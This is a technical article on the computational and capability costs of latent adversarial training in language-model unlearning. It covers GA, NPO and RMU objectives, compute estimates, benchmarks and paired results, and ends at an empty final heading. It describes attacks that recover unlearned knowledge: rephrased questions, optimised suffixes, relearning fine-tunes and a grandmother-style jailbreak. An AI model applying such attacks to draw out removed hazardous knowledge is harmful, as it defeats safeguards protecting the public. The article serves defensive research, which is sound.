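# What adversarial training costs in language model unlearning: computation, general ability and nearby knowledge

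## Unlearning objectives and the inner adversary

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though certain data had never been in its training set. For a large language model, the data might be one person's medical records, a copyrighted novel, or a collection of papers on dangerous viruses. Most unlearning methods use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Some of them add an inner adversary, an optimiser that runs inside each training step. It searches for a small change to the model's internal activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) that brings the forgotten knowledge back. The training step then updates the model to withstand that change. This takes more computation than plain unlearning, and it can also make the model lose abilities that nobody meant to remove.

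### The forget loss and the retain loss

Language models memorise parts of their training text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for removing some of it: a model may reveal private details such as social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone overcome an obstacle to building a biological weapon. The paper also cites privacy laws in the European Union and California that give people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but this is too expensive for large models. Researchers therefore use approximate methods and treat the retrained model as the ideal.

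For dangerous knowledge, the ideal is a little different. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims for a model that answers hazardous questions badly, including questions that never appeared in the unlearning data, but does not require it to match a retrained model. A model that produces nonsense whenever a hazardous topic comes up would meet this standard, even though it would not match a retrained model.

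Both aims fit one formula. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, write the usual objective as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for its continuation or answer. The forget set D_f holds the texts or questions whose knowledge the model should lose. The retain set D_r holds texts used to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged, and λ sets how much these texts count. Two retain losses are common. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training language models, pulls the model towards the retain text itself. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model's predictions and the original model's pulls the current model back towards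 the original predictions.

The retain set is in principle all the training data outside the forget set, but in practice it is a small sample. Li and colleagues collected retain texts on biology and computer security but then used general Wikipedia text instead, because retain texts too close to the forget set tended to teach the model the unlearned material again. Facts close to the forgotten topic are therefore the hardest to protect with a retain set.

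### Three forget losses

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training. Instead of lowering the prediction loss on the forget set, it raises it, which amounts to minimising the log-probability that the model π_θ gives to the forgotten answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient ascent (GA) loss has no lower bound, and its gradient does not shrink on examples the model has already forgotten. The weights therefore keep changing until the model writes gibberish on every topic, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

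Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair. It treats the forget-set answer as dispreferred relative to a reference model π_ref, normally the model before unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

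This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight for each example,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The parameter β controls how soon. At β = 0.1, a common choice, the weight is still about 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely than it was, and about 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. (For an answer of twenty tokens, the second figure needs only a threefold drop on each.) As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into GA. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic model, that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA and only logarithmically under NPO. The price of this restraint is weaker removal: in the gradient analysis of *Rethinking LLM Unlearning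 Objectives* (2025), GA acts more strongly than NPO on the data it targets.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations at one layer. In the notation of Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

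where h_θ(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets the length of the target vector, and h_frozen comes from an untouched copy of the model. The first term drives forget-set activations towards a meaningless point. The second, with weight α, holds retain-set activations where they were. RMU fails when the activations are longer than c, because the forget loss then does not converge, and for this reason Huu-Tien and colleagues find it weak at middle and late layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds a complaint that bears on nearby knowledge: the push ignores which features an activation encodes, although wanted and unwanted knowledge can share them. RMU is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

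### Why add an adversary

All three forget losses act on the forget set as written, but a user can ask for the same knowledge in different words. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling cannot name the author of Harry Potter, yet names her when asked who created the world containing Diagon Alley. A user can also ask in another language, tell the model to play a historian, or supply some background first.

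An attacker can also use an algorithm to generate the wording. Yuan and colleagues follow the question with a suffix, a string of tokens that looks like nonsense, which they optimise to make the forgotten answer as likely as possible. One version of the attack tunes the suffix on the original model, so it needs no access to the unlearned one.

A third route, open to anyone who holds the weights, is the relearning attack, in which a short fine-tuning run on a little data recovers the forgotten knowledge. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) take such recoveries as a sign that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a capability and leaves its underlying mechanisms in place. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) agree in a later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish suppressed behaviour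 and weakened internal representations from true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and conclude that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

The obvious response is to train on the attacks, but this is awkward with prompts because they consist of discrete tokens, the number of possible prompts is enormous, and each optimised suffix takes a long search. Yuan and colleagues argue that an adversarial prompt acts only by changing the model's activations, so they avoid the search by perturbing the activations directly. Activations are continuous, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. Training a model to behave as wanted under such attacks is called latent adversarial training (LAT). Yuan and colleagues' framework, latent adversarial unlearning (LAU), adds a latent attack to GA and NPO, producing AdvGA and AdvNPO. Sheshadri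 and colleagues add one to GA and RMU, among other methods.

Many possible activations correspond to no prompt, so a model trained with LAT may lose useful behaviour by learning to resist states that no user could cause. A real prompt may also move the activations further than the training attack was allowed to. Relearning changes the weights, which perturbing the activations imitates at best indirectly, so whether LAT helps against relearning has to be tested by experiment.

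### The min-max objective and one training step

With the adversary included, the objective becomes a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \ell_f\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta;\,\theta\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The vector δ perturbs the activations h_θ(x) of one layer, called the perturbation layer, and the layers above turn the perturbed activations into a prediction. The L2 (Euclidean) norm of δ can be at most ε, the norm budget. For GA and NPO, the forget loss rises with the probability of the forgotten answer, so the inner maximization finds the perturbation that best restores that answer. Yuan and colleagues reverse the signs, so they maximize over weights and minimize over perturbations.

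AdvNPO perturbs only the current model, not the reference model. Under plain NPO, an example whose answer has become very unlikely contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If a perturbation can still make that answer likely, the ratio π_θ/π_ref rises and the weight W rises with it, so the example contributes to the gradient again.

A training step begins with a batch from the forget set. The model processes it up to the perturbation layer, which gives one activation vector for each token. The inner adversary starts from a perturbation that is zero or small and random, and improves it by projected gradient descent while the weights stay fixed:

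$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

Each update moves δ in the direction that makes the forgotten answer more likely, by a distance set by the step size η. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection Π_ε shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. The adversary repeats this for K attack steps.

Next, the model computes the forget loss and its gradient with respect to the weights, with the final δ added to the activations and held fixed. Holding δ fixed needs justification because the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which set out the min-max view for neural networks, justifies it with Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at a solution of the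 inner problem is a descent direction for the whole problem. The guarantee assumes that the adversary has found the worst perturbation, but a few gradient steps in a deep network only approximate it.

The retain loss is computed last, on a batch from the retain set, without perturbation. The weight update adds its gradient, multiplied by λ, to the forget gradient. Some designs instead alternate the two kinds of update. Sheshadri and colleagues either interleave latent attacks with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data or add a KL penalty on such data.

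The forget loss applies throughout a ball of radius ε around each forget-set activation, or at least at the worst point the adversary can find there, while the retain loss applies only at the retain-set activations themselves. If harmless text on a related subject produces activations inside one of these balls, the forget loss may damage the model's performance on that text, and the retain loss will reflect the damage only if the retain set contains similar text. This is a reason to expect damage to nearby knowledge, but experiments have to show how large it is.

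### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues distinguish two goals for the adversary. In an untargeted attack, it raises the model's loss on the desired output y, and any departure from good behaviour will do. In a targeted attack, it lowers the loss on a specified bad output ỹ:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x)+\delta,\;y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x)+\delta,\;\tilde y\big)$$

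Untargeted and targeted attacks differ clearly when the model should give a particular reply, such as a refusal. An untargeted attack might then find a perturbation that yields only garbled text, and the model would be trained to resist a harmless failure. A targeted attack looks for a perturbation that produces the harmful answer. The distinction mostly disappears with GA and NPO because neither specifies a good answer, so raising the forget loss is the same as restoring the forgotten answer. LAU is a targeted attack in this sense. RMU's forget loss contains no answer probability, so anyone adding an adversary to it has to choose the adversary's goal separately.

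### The three settings

One of the three choices that define the adversary is which layer to perturb, which determines how much of the network lies downstream of the attack. Yuan and colleagues perturb only the fourth layer in their main experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues' rule of thumb is to perturb four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own norm budget. They perturb only the prompt tokens.

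The norm budget, ε, limits how far the adversary can move the activations. Its value means little by itself because typical activation lengths differ across layers and models. The same ε could be a small change in one layer and overwhelm the original activations in another, so two papers that report the same ε may be describing attacks of quite different strength.

The number of attack steps, K, determines how thoroughly the adversary searches within its budget, and each step adds computation. Yuan and colleagues use six steps. With K = 0, the perturbation stays at its starting value, so a random start still adds some noise to the activations.

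### Costs and yardsticks

Adding an adversary requires extra passes through the network before each weight update. It can also weaken the model's general knowledge and reasoning, its fluency, and its recall of harmless facts close to the forgotten topic. For both effects, the relevant comparison is between the same method with and without its adversary, since GA can wreck a model on its own.

The usual test of general ability is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It has 57 multiple-choice tasks in the humanities, social sciences, sciences and professional subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional examinations, and random guessing scores 25%. Because MMLU covers so many tasks, its average changes little when a model gets worse at only a few of them. If all tasks counted equally, a 30-point fall in one would lower the average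 by about half a point. *AGIEval* (2023) is a second measure, with 20 tasks from examinations written for people. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that AGIEval has 8,062 questions in Chinese and English, from sources such as the SAT, the Gaokao, the LSAT and mathematics competitions.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues commissioned several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, covering material that is a precursor to dangerous information or closely related to it. Unlearning aims to lower accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing, without changing accuracy on MMLU. MMLU includes virology and computer security, so scores on those subjects show whether unlearning has also damaged legitimate knowledge.

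*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each, written by GPT-4. A model first learns all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts exist nowhere else, the experimenter can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with this one, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. Model utility combines scores on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world.

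*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people. It supplies no forget texts, so the model under test first writes its own. The benchmark then measures what the model still knows, using fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and questions disguised in nine adversarial ways. The score is ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears, in order, in the reply. RWKU also has a neighbour set of questions on harmless facts close to the forgotten topic, which the model should still answer. For example, after forgetting Stephen King, the model should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should know who played Jack Torrance in the film. Utility tests cover MMLU, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. The fluency score is an entropy computed over pairs and triples of words, so it penalises repetition, but varied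 nonsense can score well.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria that reflect the viewpoints of the data's owner and the company that runs the model. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a forgotten passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. KnowMem measures how closely the model's answers to questions about the text match the correct ones. PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could tell that the text was once in the training data, relative to a retrained model. It should be close to zero, because an abnormally high loss on the forgotten text reveals that the model was trained on it, just as a low loss does. The fourth criterion is KnowMem on the retain set, and the last two track performance as the forget set grows and as deletion requests arrive one after another. TOFU also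 draws part of its utility score from the retain set. A method that uses a retain loss trains on that set, so these scores are weaker evidence about neighbouring facts than scores on RWKU's neighbour set.

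## Extra passes, time and memory

### Counting passes

The simplest estimate of what an inner adversary adds to the cost of training treats a forward pass and the backward pass that follows it as one pair, and assumes that the forget and retain batches are the same size. A plain unlearning step then costs two pairs, one for each batch. An adversary that takes K attack steps adds K pairs on the forget batch, so the step becomes more expensive by a factor of

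$$\frac{K+2}{2}$$

A training step with six attack steps, the number Yuan and colleagues use, takes four times as much computation as a plain one. With four attack steps, it takes three times as much.

This overstates the added computation, because an attack step takes less work than a weight update. Nearly all the computation in a large language model is matrix multiplication, and the backward pass needs about twice as much of it as the forward pass. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs, and the other half computes gradients for the weights. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the input gradients. It can also skip the layers below the perturbation layer, because their output does not depend on the perturbation. The program can compute that output once, store it, and start every attack step from there.

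Let one unit be the cost of a forward pass through the whole network. A plain step costs three units for each batch, or six in total. If the network has L layers and the adversary perturbs the output of layer l, each attack step costs 2(1 − l/L) units, half for the forward pass and half for the backward pass. The relative cost of a training step is then

$$\frac{6+2K(1-l/L)}{6} \;=\; 1+\frac{K}{3}\left(1-\frac{l}{L}\right)$$

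For a 32-layer model attacked at layer 4, each attack step takes 2 × 28/32 = 1.75 units. Six attack steps add 10.5 units to the plain step's 6, for a total of 16.5, or 2.75 times the plain step. With four attack steps at layer 10, each takes 2 × 22/32 = 1.375 units and the total is 11.5, or about 1.9 times the plain step.

These figures are estimates, not measured times. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for text classifiers, the attack takes about two-thirds of the computation when latent adversarial training uses eight attack steps. Its training objective also combines a clean loss with a loss under attack. For eight steps at layer 4 of 32, the formula above gives a share of 70%, while the simple count of pairs gives 80%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the paper's figure also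 comes from a rule for estimating arithmetic operations, not from measured time.

### What changes the estimate

The answer depends on how the programmer writes the attack and what else the training step contains. The table shows both examples recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | K = 6, layer 4 | K = 4, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.75 | 1.9 |
| No caching of the lower layers | 2.9 | 2.1 |
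| No caching, and weight gradients at every attack step | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient checkpointing | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reference model on the forget batch | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Caching matters little when the attack is near the bottom of the network. Avoiding the calculation of weight gradients that are discarded during the attack matters more. If the program calculates them and also skips caching, the computation is back to (K+2)/2.

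Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This raises the computation for an ordinary forward-backward pair from three units to four, and for a pair in an attack from two to three, so the ratio rises slightly. The reference model that NPO needs lowers the ratio, because it adds the same forward pass with or without an adversary. AdvNPO doesn't perturb the reference model, so one pass per batch is enough.

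Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. They remove most of the weight-gradient computation from the plain step but don't reduce the attack's computation, so the attack takes up a larger share of the total. Sheshadri and colleagues use LoRA when they add a latent attack to GA.

An adversary that attacks several layers together can optimise all the perturbations in the same passes, which only have to start at the lowest attacked layer. In their refusal experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attack layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 jointly, which takes about as much computation as attacking layer 8 alone. An adversary that perturbs all the weights cannot skip the lower layers.

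RMU needs a separate calculation because its loss depends only on the activations at one layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues train only that layer and the two below it. If the RMU layer is the seventh of 32, a plain RMU step can stop there, and it takes about as much computation as 33 forward passes through a single layer. It consists of three forward passes through seven layers (the forget batch, the retain batch, and the retain batch again in the frozen copy) and two backward passes through three layers. But the adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues add is designed to restore the model's predictions of the forget text, so each attack step has to run through to the output. Six attack steps starting at layer 6 would add the equivalent of another 312 single-layer passes, so the whole step would take about ten times as much computation as plain RMU. The ratio is smaller if the plain RMU code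 runs the upper layers anyway.

### Latent attacks and token searches

Sheshadri and colleagues report compute for refusal training, in which a chat model learns to turn down harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat and counted every forward and backward pass. Training against latent attacks took 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training. R2D2, which trains against adversarial suffixes found by searching over tokens, took 6,558 times as many.

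The paper does not state how many attack steps produced the 9. Setting (K+2)/2 equal to 9 gives K = 16, but refusal training does not quite fit that formula. It uses two replies to each harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, plus a batch of harmless conversation. If each of these counts as a pair, a plain step has three pairs, each attack step adds two, and K is 12. The 9 is therefore a poor guide to how much computation unlearning takes with six attack steps at one layer.

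R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as the latent method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The difference comes largely from parallel computing, which Sheshadri and colleagues leave out of their pass count. R2D2's token search uses a gradient to shortlist possible replacements, runs the model on each candidate suffix, and keeps the best. The candidates are independent, so a GPU can process many in one batch and several GPUs can share the work, but each candidate still counts as a separate pass. Latent attack steps have to run one after another because each starts from the previous step's perturbation. GPU hours better measure what a user pays, while pass counts are easier to compare across different hardware. When latent attacks are compared with plain training, the ratios of passes and GPU hours should be closer, since an attack step uses the same batch as the weight update.

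Sheshadri and colleagues ran the R2D2 experiments on eight GPUs and all the others on a single A100 or H100. Every training run finished in under 12 hours, so R2D2 used less than 96 GPU hours. The latent run used about a thirty-sixth as much, or less than three GPU hours. In absolute terms, one run on a model of this size takes little compute.

The method of counting forward and backward passes together comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). The adversary in that paper changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. It takes ten steps, or 20 passes, for each adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that an R2D2 example requires about 128.5 times as much computation, which would be 2,570 passes. The ratio grows to 299 over a whole training run, so the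 two methods must also differ in the amount of training.

Embedding-space attacks take little computation compared with token searches, but no less than attacks on later layers. Every attack step goes through the whole network, so the formula above becomes 1 + K/3. Six steps would take 3 times the computation of a plain training step, against 2.75 times at layer 4, and ten steps would take about 4.3 times. In Sheshadri and colleagues' count, embedding attacks alone also come to 9 times plain training, and adding the four latent layers does not raise the figure.

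Both kinds of attack can be made to use less computation. R2D2 reuses an attack over several weight updates, and a latent method could do the same or skip the attack on some steps. He et al. find the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, then apply it to the full model. To make the copy, they score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, and remove the lowest-scoring quarter. This cuts the computation per training step by about 20%. Combined with a defence that trains only about 0.01% as many parameters as the model has, it saves 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. These experiments only tested classifiers, so they don't show whether a perturbation found on the smaller copy would restore forgotten knowledge in the full model.

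### Timings from unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues give no compute figures for their unlearning experiments. Yuan and colleagues report using four A100 GPUs but give no training times in their main text, so neither paper provides a measured overhead to compare with the 2.75. Two 2026 papers report timings for unlearning methods that add work to each step without a latent attacker, and these give some idea of how well pass counts predict time.

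*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a bilevel method, which runs one optimisation inside another. The inner loop takes three training steps on the retain set to repair damage. The outer loop then takes one forgetting step, with a penalty that grows if the retain loss exceeds a limit. The paper compares the training times of BLADE and seven other methods on one H100 with gradient checkpointing. The table gives some of these times in minutes. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and KnowUndo is a benchmark for removing copyrighted and private material.

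| Benchmark | GA | GradDiff | NPO | BLADE | BLADE ÷ NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1B model | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| TOFU, 3B model | 3.3 | 15.4 | 23.9 | 38.2 | 1.6 |
| MUSE Books | 22.2 | 42.6 | 93.8 | 111.7 | 1.2 |
| MUSE News | 59.4 | 102.8 | 119.3 | 133.5 | 1.1 |
| KnowUndo copyright | 6.7 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 43.5 | 1.2 |
| KnowUndo privacy | 3.0 | 34.4 | 26.9 | 43.0 | 1.6 |

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues summarise BLADE's training time as roughly 1.5 to 2 times that of most baselines. BLADE takes 1.1 to 2.2 times as long as NPO and up to 14 times as long as plain GA, which uses no retain set.

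A BLADE step contains five forward-backward pairs (three for repair, one for forgetting, one to check the retain loss), so by a simple count it should take 2.5 times as much computation as a plain step. The total times differ from this ratio partly because BLADE needs more steps to converge on TOFU and fewer on MUSE and KnowUndo. A latent adversary could also change the number of steps. The whole run would take less than 2.75 times the computation of a plain run if the attack makes the model forget in fewer updates, and more if it slows convergence.

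The times for GradDiff and NPO show that estimates based on counting passes can be far off. If both methods use the same batches, NPO's reference model adds one forward pass to six units of work, or about 17%, but NPO took from 0.8 to 2.7 times as long as GradDiff. Memory limits, batch arrangement and data loading can all change the running time without changing the number of passes. An estimate of 2.75 for a latent attack could easily be wrong by a similar margin on a particular machine.

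The second method's training time matches its pass count better. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) add a loss, called CLReg, that pushes the activations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. It needs one extra forward pass per iteration and increased training time on TOFU by 34–49%. This is between the roughly 17% that a forward pass alone would add to a plain step and the 50% total if the new loss also requires a full backward pass through the same examples, which it may. By the same arithmetic, each attack step at layer 4 adds 29%, and six add 175%.

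Extra computation also complicates comparisons of quality, because the plain method might improve with the same amount. Comparing an adversarial method with its plain version at equal numbers of updates doesn't test this. Tang and Khanna did test it with SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model. They trained one model for five epochs with CLReg and the retain loss, then for ten epochs with ordinary SimNPO. Its combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, against 0.688 for SimNPO alone after ten epochs. But SimNPO alone reached 0.734 after fifteen epochs, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer training. NPO gained much less from the extra epochs, rising from 0.648 to 0.654.

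### Memory

A latent attack needs little extra memory because the perturbation is only one vector per token. For 16 texts of 512 tokens and activations with 4,096 dimensions, it contains about 34 million numbers, or 134 megabytes at four bytes each. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, before counting gradients and optimiser state. The program can free the activations from each attack step before starting the next, so peak memory should be close to that of plain training.

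A reference model takes up much more memory because it is a second copy of the network. On both MUSE datasets, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues recorded peak memory of 79.2 gigabytes for NPO, 39.5 for GradDiff and 19.3 for BLADE. BLADE needs less because it uses low-rank adapters, which a method with a latent attacker can also use. Adding the adversary mainly makes training longer, but the choice between GA and NPO, or between full fine-tuning and adapters, may determine whether someone with a single GPU can do unlearning at all.

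### Tuning

Finding settings that work takes additional training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues swept the perturbation bound in every experiment and also tried different combinations of layers. They describe latent adversarial training as hard to configure because results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. They also had to handle numerical failures to keep training stable.

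Each setting multiplies the number of runs. Four layers, four norm budgets and three numbers of attack steps make 48 combinations. If an average run takes 2.75 times as much computation as a plain one, the whole search takes as much as 132 plain runs. The plain method's learning rate and retain weight also need tuning, and if they interact with the adversary's settings, they multiply the number of runs again.

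Tuning one setting at a time would take less computation, but the settings affect one another. When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked RMU two layers below its target layer, they had to use a smaller norm budget, because a larger one let the adversary prevent the model from unlearning. They kept the search manageable by using the target layer and trained layers that earlier work had chosen for RMU. Tang and Khanna similarly fixed two of their loss weights at 1.

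Published totals do not always include tuning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report about 450 GPU hours for all their training and evaluation, excluding failed attempts and parameter sweeps. Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU hours for their experiments and still suggest that a fuller search might find better trade-offs between robustness and usefulness. They also limited their evaluation, testing robustness on only 40 harmful prompts because token-search attacks take so long, and using only 100 questions per MMLU category. A group with less computing time may have to accept a poorly tuned adversary and a loss of ability that a longer search could have avoided.

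## Paired experiments on general benchmark scores

Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) ran three unlearning methods with and without an adversary and gave both versions the same tests. One method removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat. The other two, RMU and a form of GA, removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. The adversary lowered general benchmark scores for the Harry Potter method and RMU but raised them for GA.

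### Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a method by Eldan and Russinovich (2023) that fine-tunes a model on a rewritten version of the books, with generic content in place of anything specific to them. They added a second loss that makes the model worse at predicting the original books, and called this contrastive version WHP-C. They also mixed in batches of ordinary conversation to stabilise training. The adversarial version, WHP-C-LAT, trains the model under perturbations chosen to help it predict the original text. They trained every version on 100 batches of 16 texts, with four steps on each batch.

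The researchers measured forgetting by having GPT-4 grade the model's continuations of prompts about the books. A continuation scores 1 if it reveals a name or detail unique to Harry Potter, 0.2 if it contains only typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The average is called the familiarity score. They repeated the test in Spanish, with a jailbreak (the user says they are forgetting the books a grandmother used to read aloud and need help), and with a summary or a passage of the books in the prompt.

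The last column of the table shows the change LAT made divided by the standard error of that change, which combines the standard errors of the two means.

| Measure | Original | WHP-C | WHP-C-LAT | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.467 | 0.456 | 0.439 | −2.5 |
| Familiarity, basic | 0.533 | 0.042 | 0.027 | −2.3 |
| Familiarity, Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 | −5.8 |
| Familiarity, jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 | −4.8 |
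| Familiarity, summary in prompt | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 | −5.4 |
| Familiarity, passage in prompt | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 | −0.2 |

WHP-C lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points, and adding LAT lowered it by another 1.7. Guessing scores 25%, so those 1.7 points are about 8% of Llama-2's original margin over guessing. MMLU has no subject on children's fantasy, so the loss probably isn't confined to topics close to the Harry Potter books.

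In return, the model leaked less under three of the four attacks, most clearly when the prompt included a summary, where familiarity fell from 0.116 to 0.039. But WHP-C had already removed most of the familiarity on every test, so the adversary could only reduce what little remained. A publisher worried about any trace of the text might accept the loss of 1.7 points, while a developer who only wants the model to stop reciting plot details in ordinary use would gain little.

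The familiarity score may also overstate how much all of these methods unlearn. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, found that the original WHP model scores well on familiarity but answers Harry Potter questions about as well as it did before unlearning. If the same is true of WHP-C-LAT, part of the improvement from adversarial training comes from changing how the model continues a text without removing the facts.

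### Hazardous knowledge

In the second pair of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. For each method, they trained three models with different random seeds and evaluated them with 1,000 samples.

Their GA is gentler than the basic version because its loss cannot fall below zero. It minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the forget text. It still did a lot of damage, as the table shows.

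| Measure | Original | GA | GA-LAT | Change ÷ standard error | RMU | RMU-LAT | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.599 | 0.480 | 0.566 | +6.2 | 0.592 | 0.580 | −2.7 |
| AGIEval | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.321 | +0.3 | 0.358 | 0.337 | −3.3 |
| WMDP biology | 0.625 | 0.374 | 0.269 | −1.9 | 0.319 | 0.250 | −2.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.432 | 0.301 | 0.296 | −0.1 | 0.284 | 0.244 | −3.5 |
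| Biology after relearning | – | 0.630 | 0.554 | −1.9 | 0.503 | 0.430 | −0.8 |
| Cybersecurity after relearning | – | 0.422 | 0.400 | −1.5 | 0.350 | 0.310 | −1.7 |

With only three runs of each method, a change has to be at least roughly three standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 8.6-point rise in MMLU from adding LAT to GA is well above that threshold. Adding LAT to RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1, which are both borderline changes. However, they are in the same direction as each other and the Harry Potter result, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

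The standard errors also cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A score near 60% on 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, although much of this cancels when both models answer the same questions.

The rise in AGIEval from 0.302 to 0.321 is hard to judge because the paper reports a standard error of 0.06 for GA-LAT, about ten times as large as those of the other methods. If that figure is correct, at least one of the three runs must have scored higher than the original model or only about 0.2, no better than guessing. It seems more likely to be a misprint for 0.006, which would make the gain 2.4 standard errors, about as well supported as the losses with RMU.

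Adding LAT to GA recovered 72% of the MMLU points that GA had lost, but only about 20% of the AGIEval points. GA-LAT still scored worse than plain RMU on both tests. Plain RMU also left less knowledge after relearning, and GA-LAT beat it only on WMDP biology before relearning. Switching from GA to RMU is therefore a better choice than adding an adversary to GA, and it takes less computation.

The GA comparison may not isolate the effect of the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues interleaved fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, to stabilise training. They describe this step straight after the adversary and don't make clear whether the plain GA runs also included it. If only the GA-LAT runs did, some of the 8.6 points may have come from the Alpaca fine-tuning.

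### What relearning recovers

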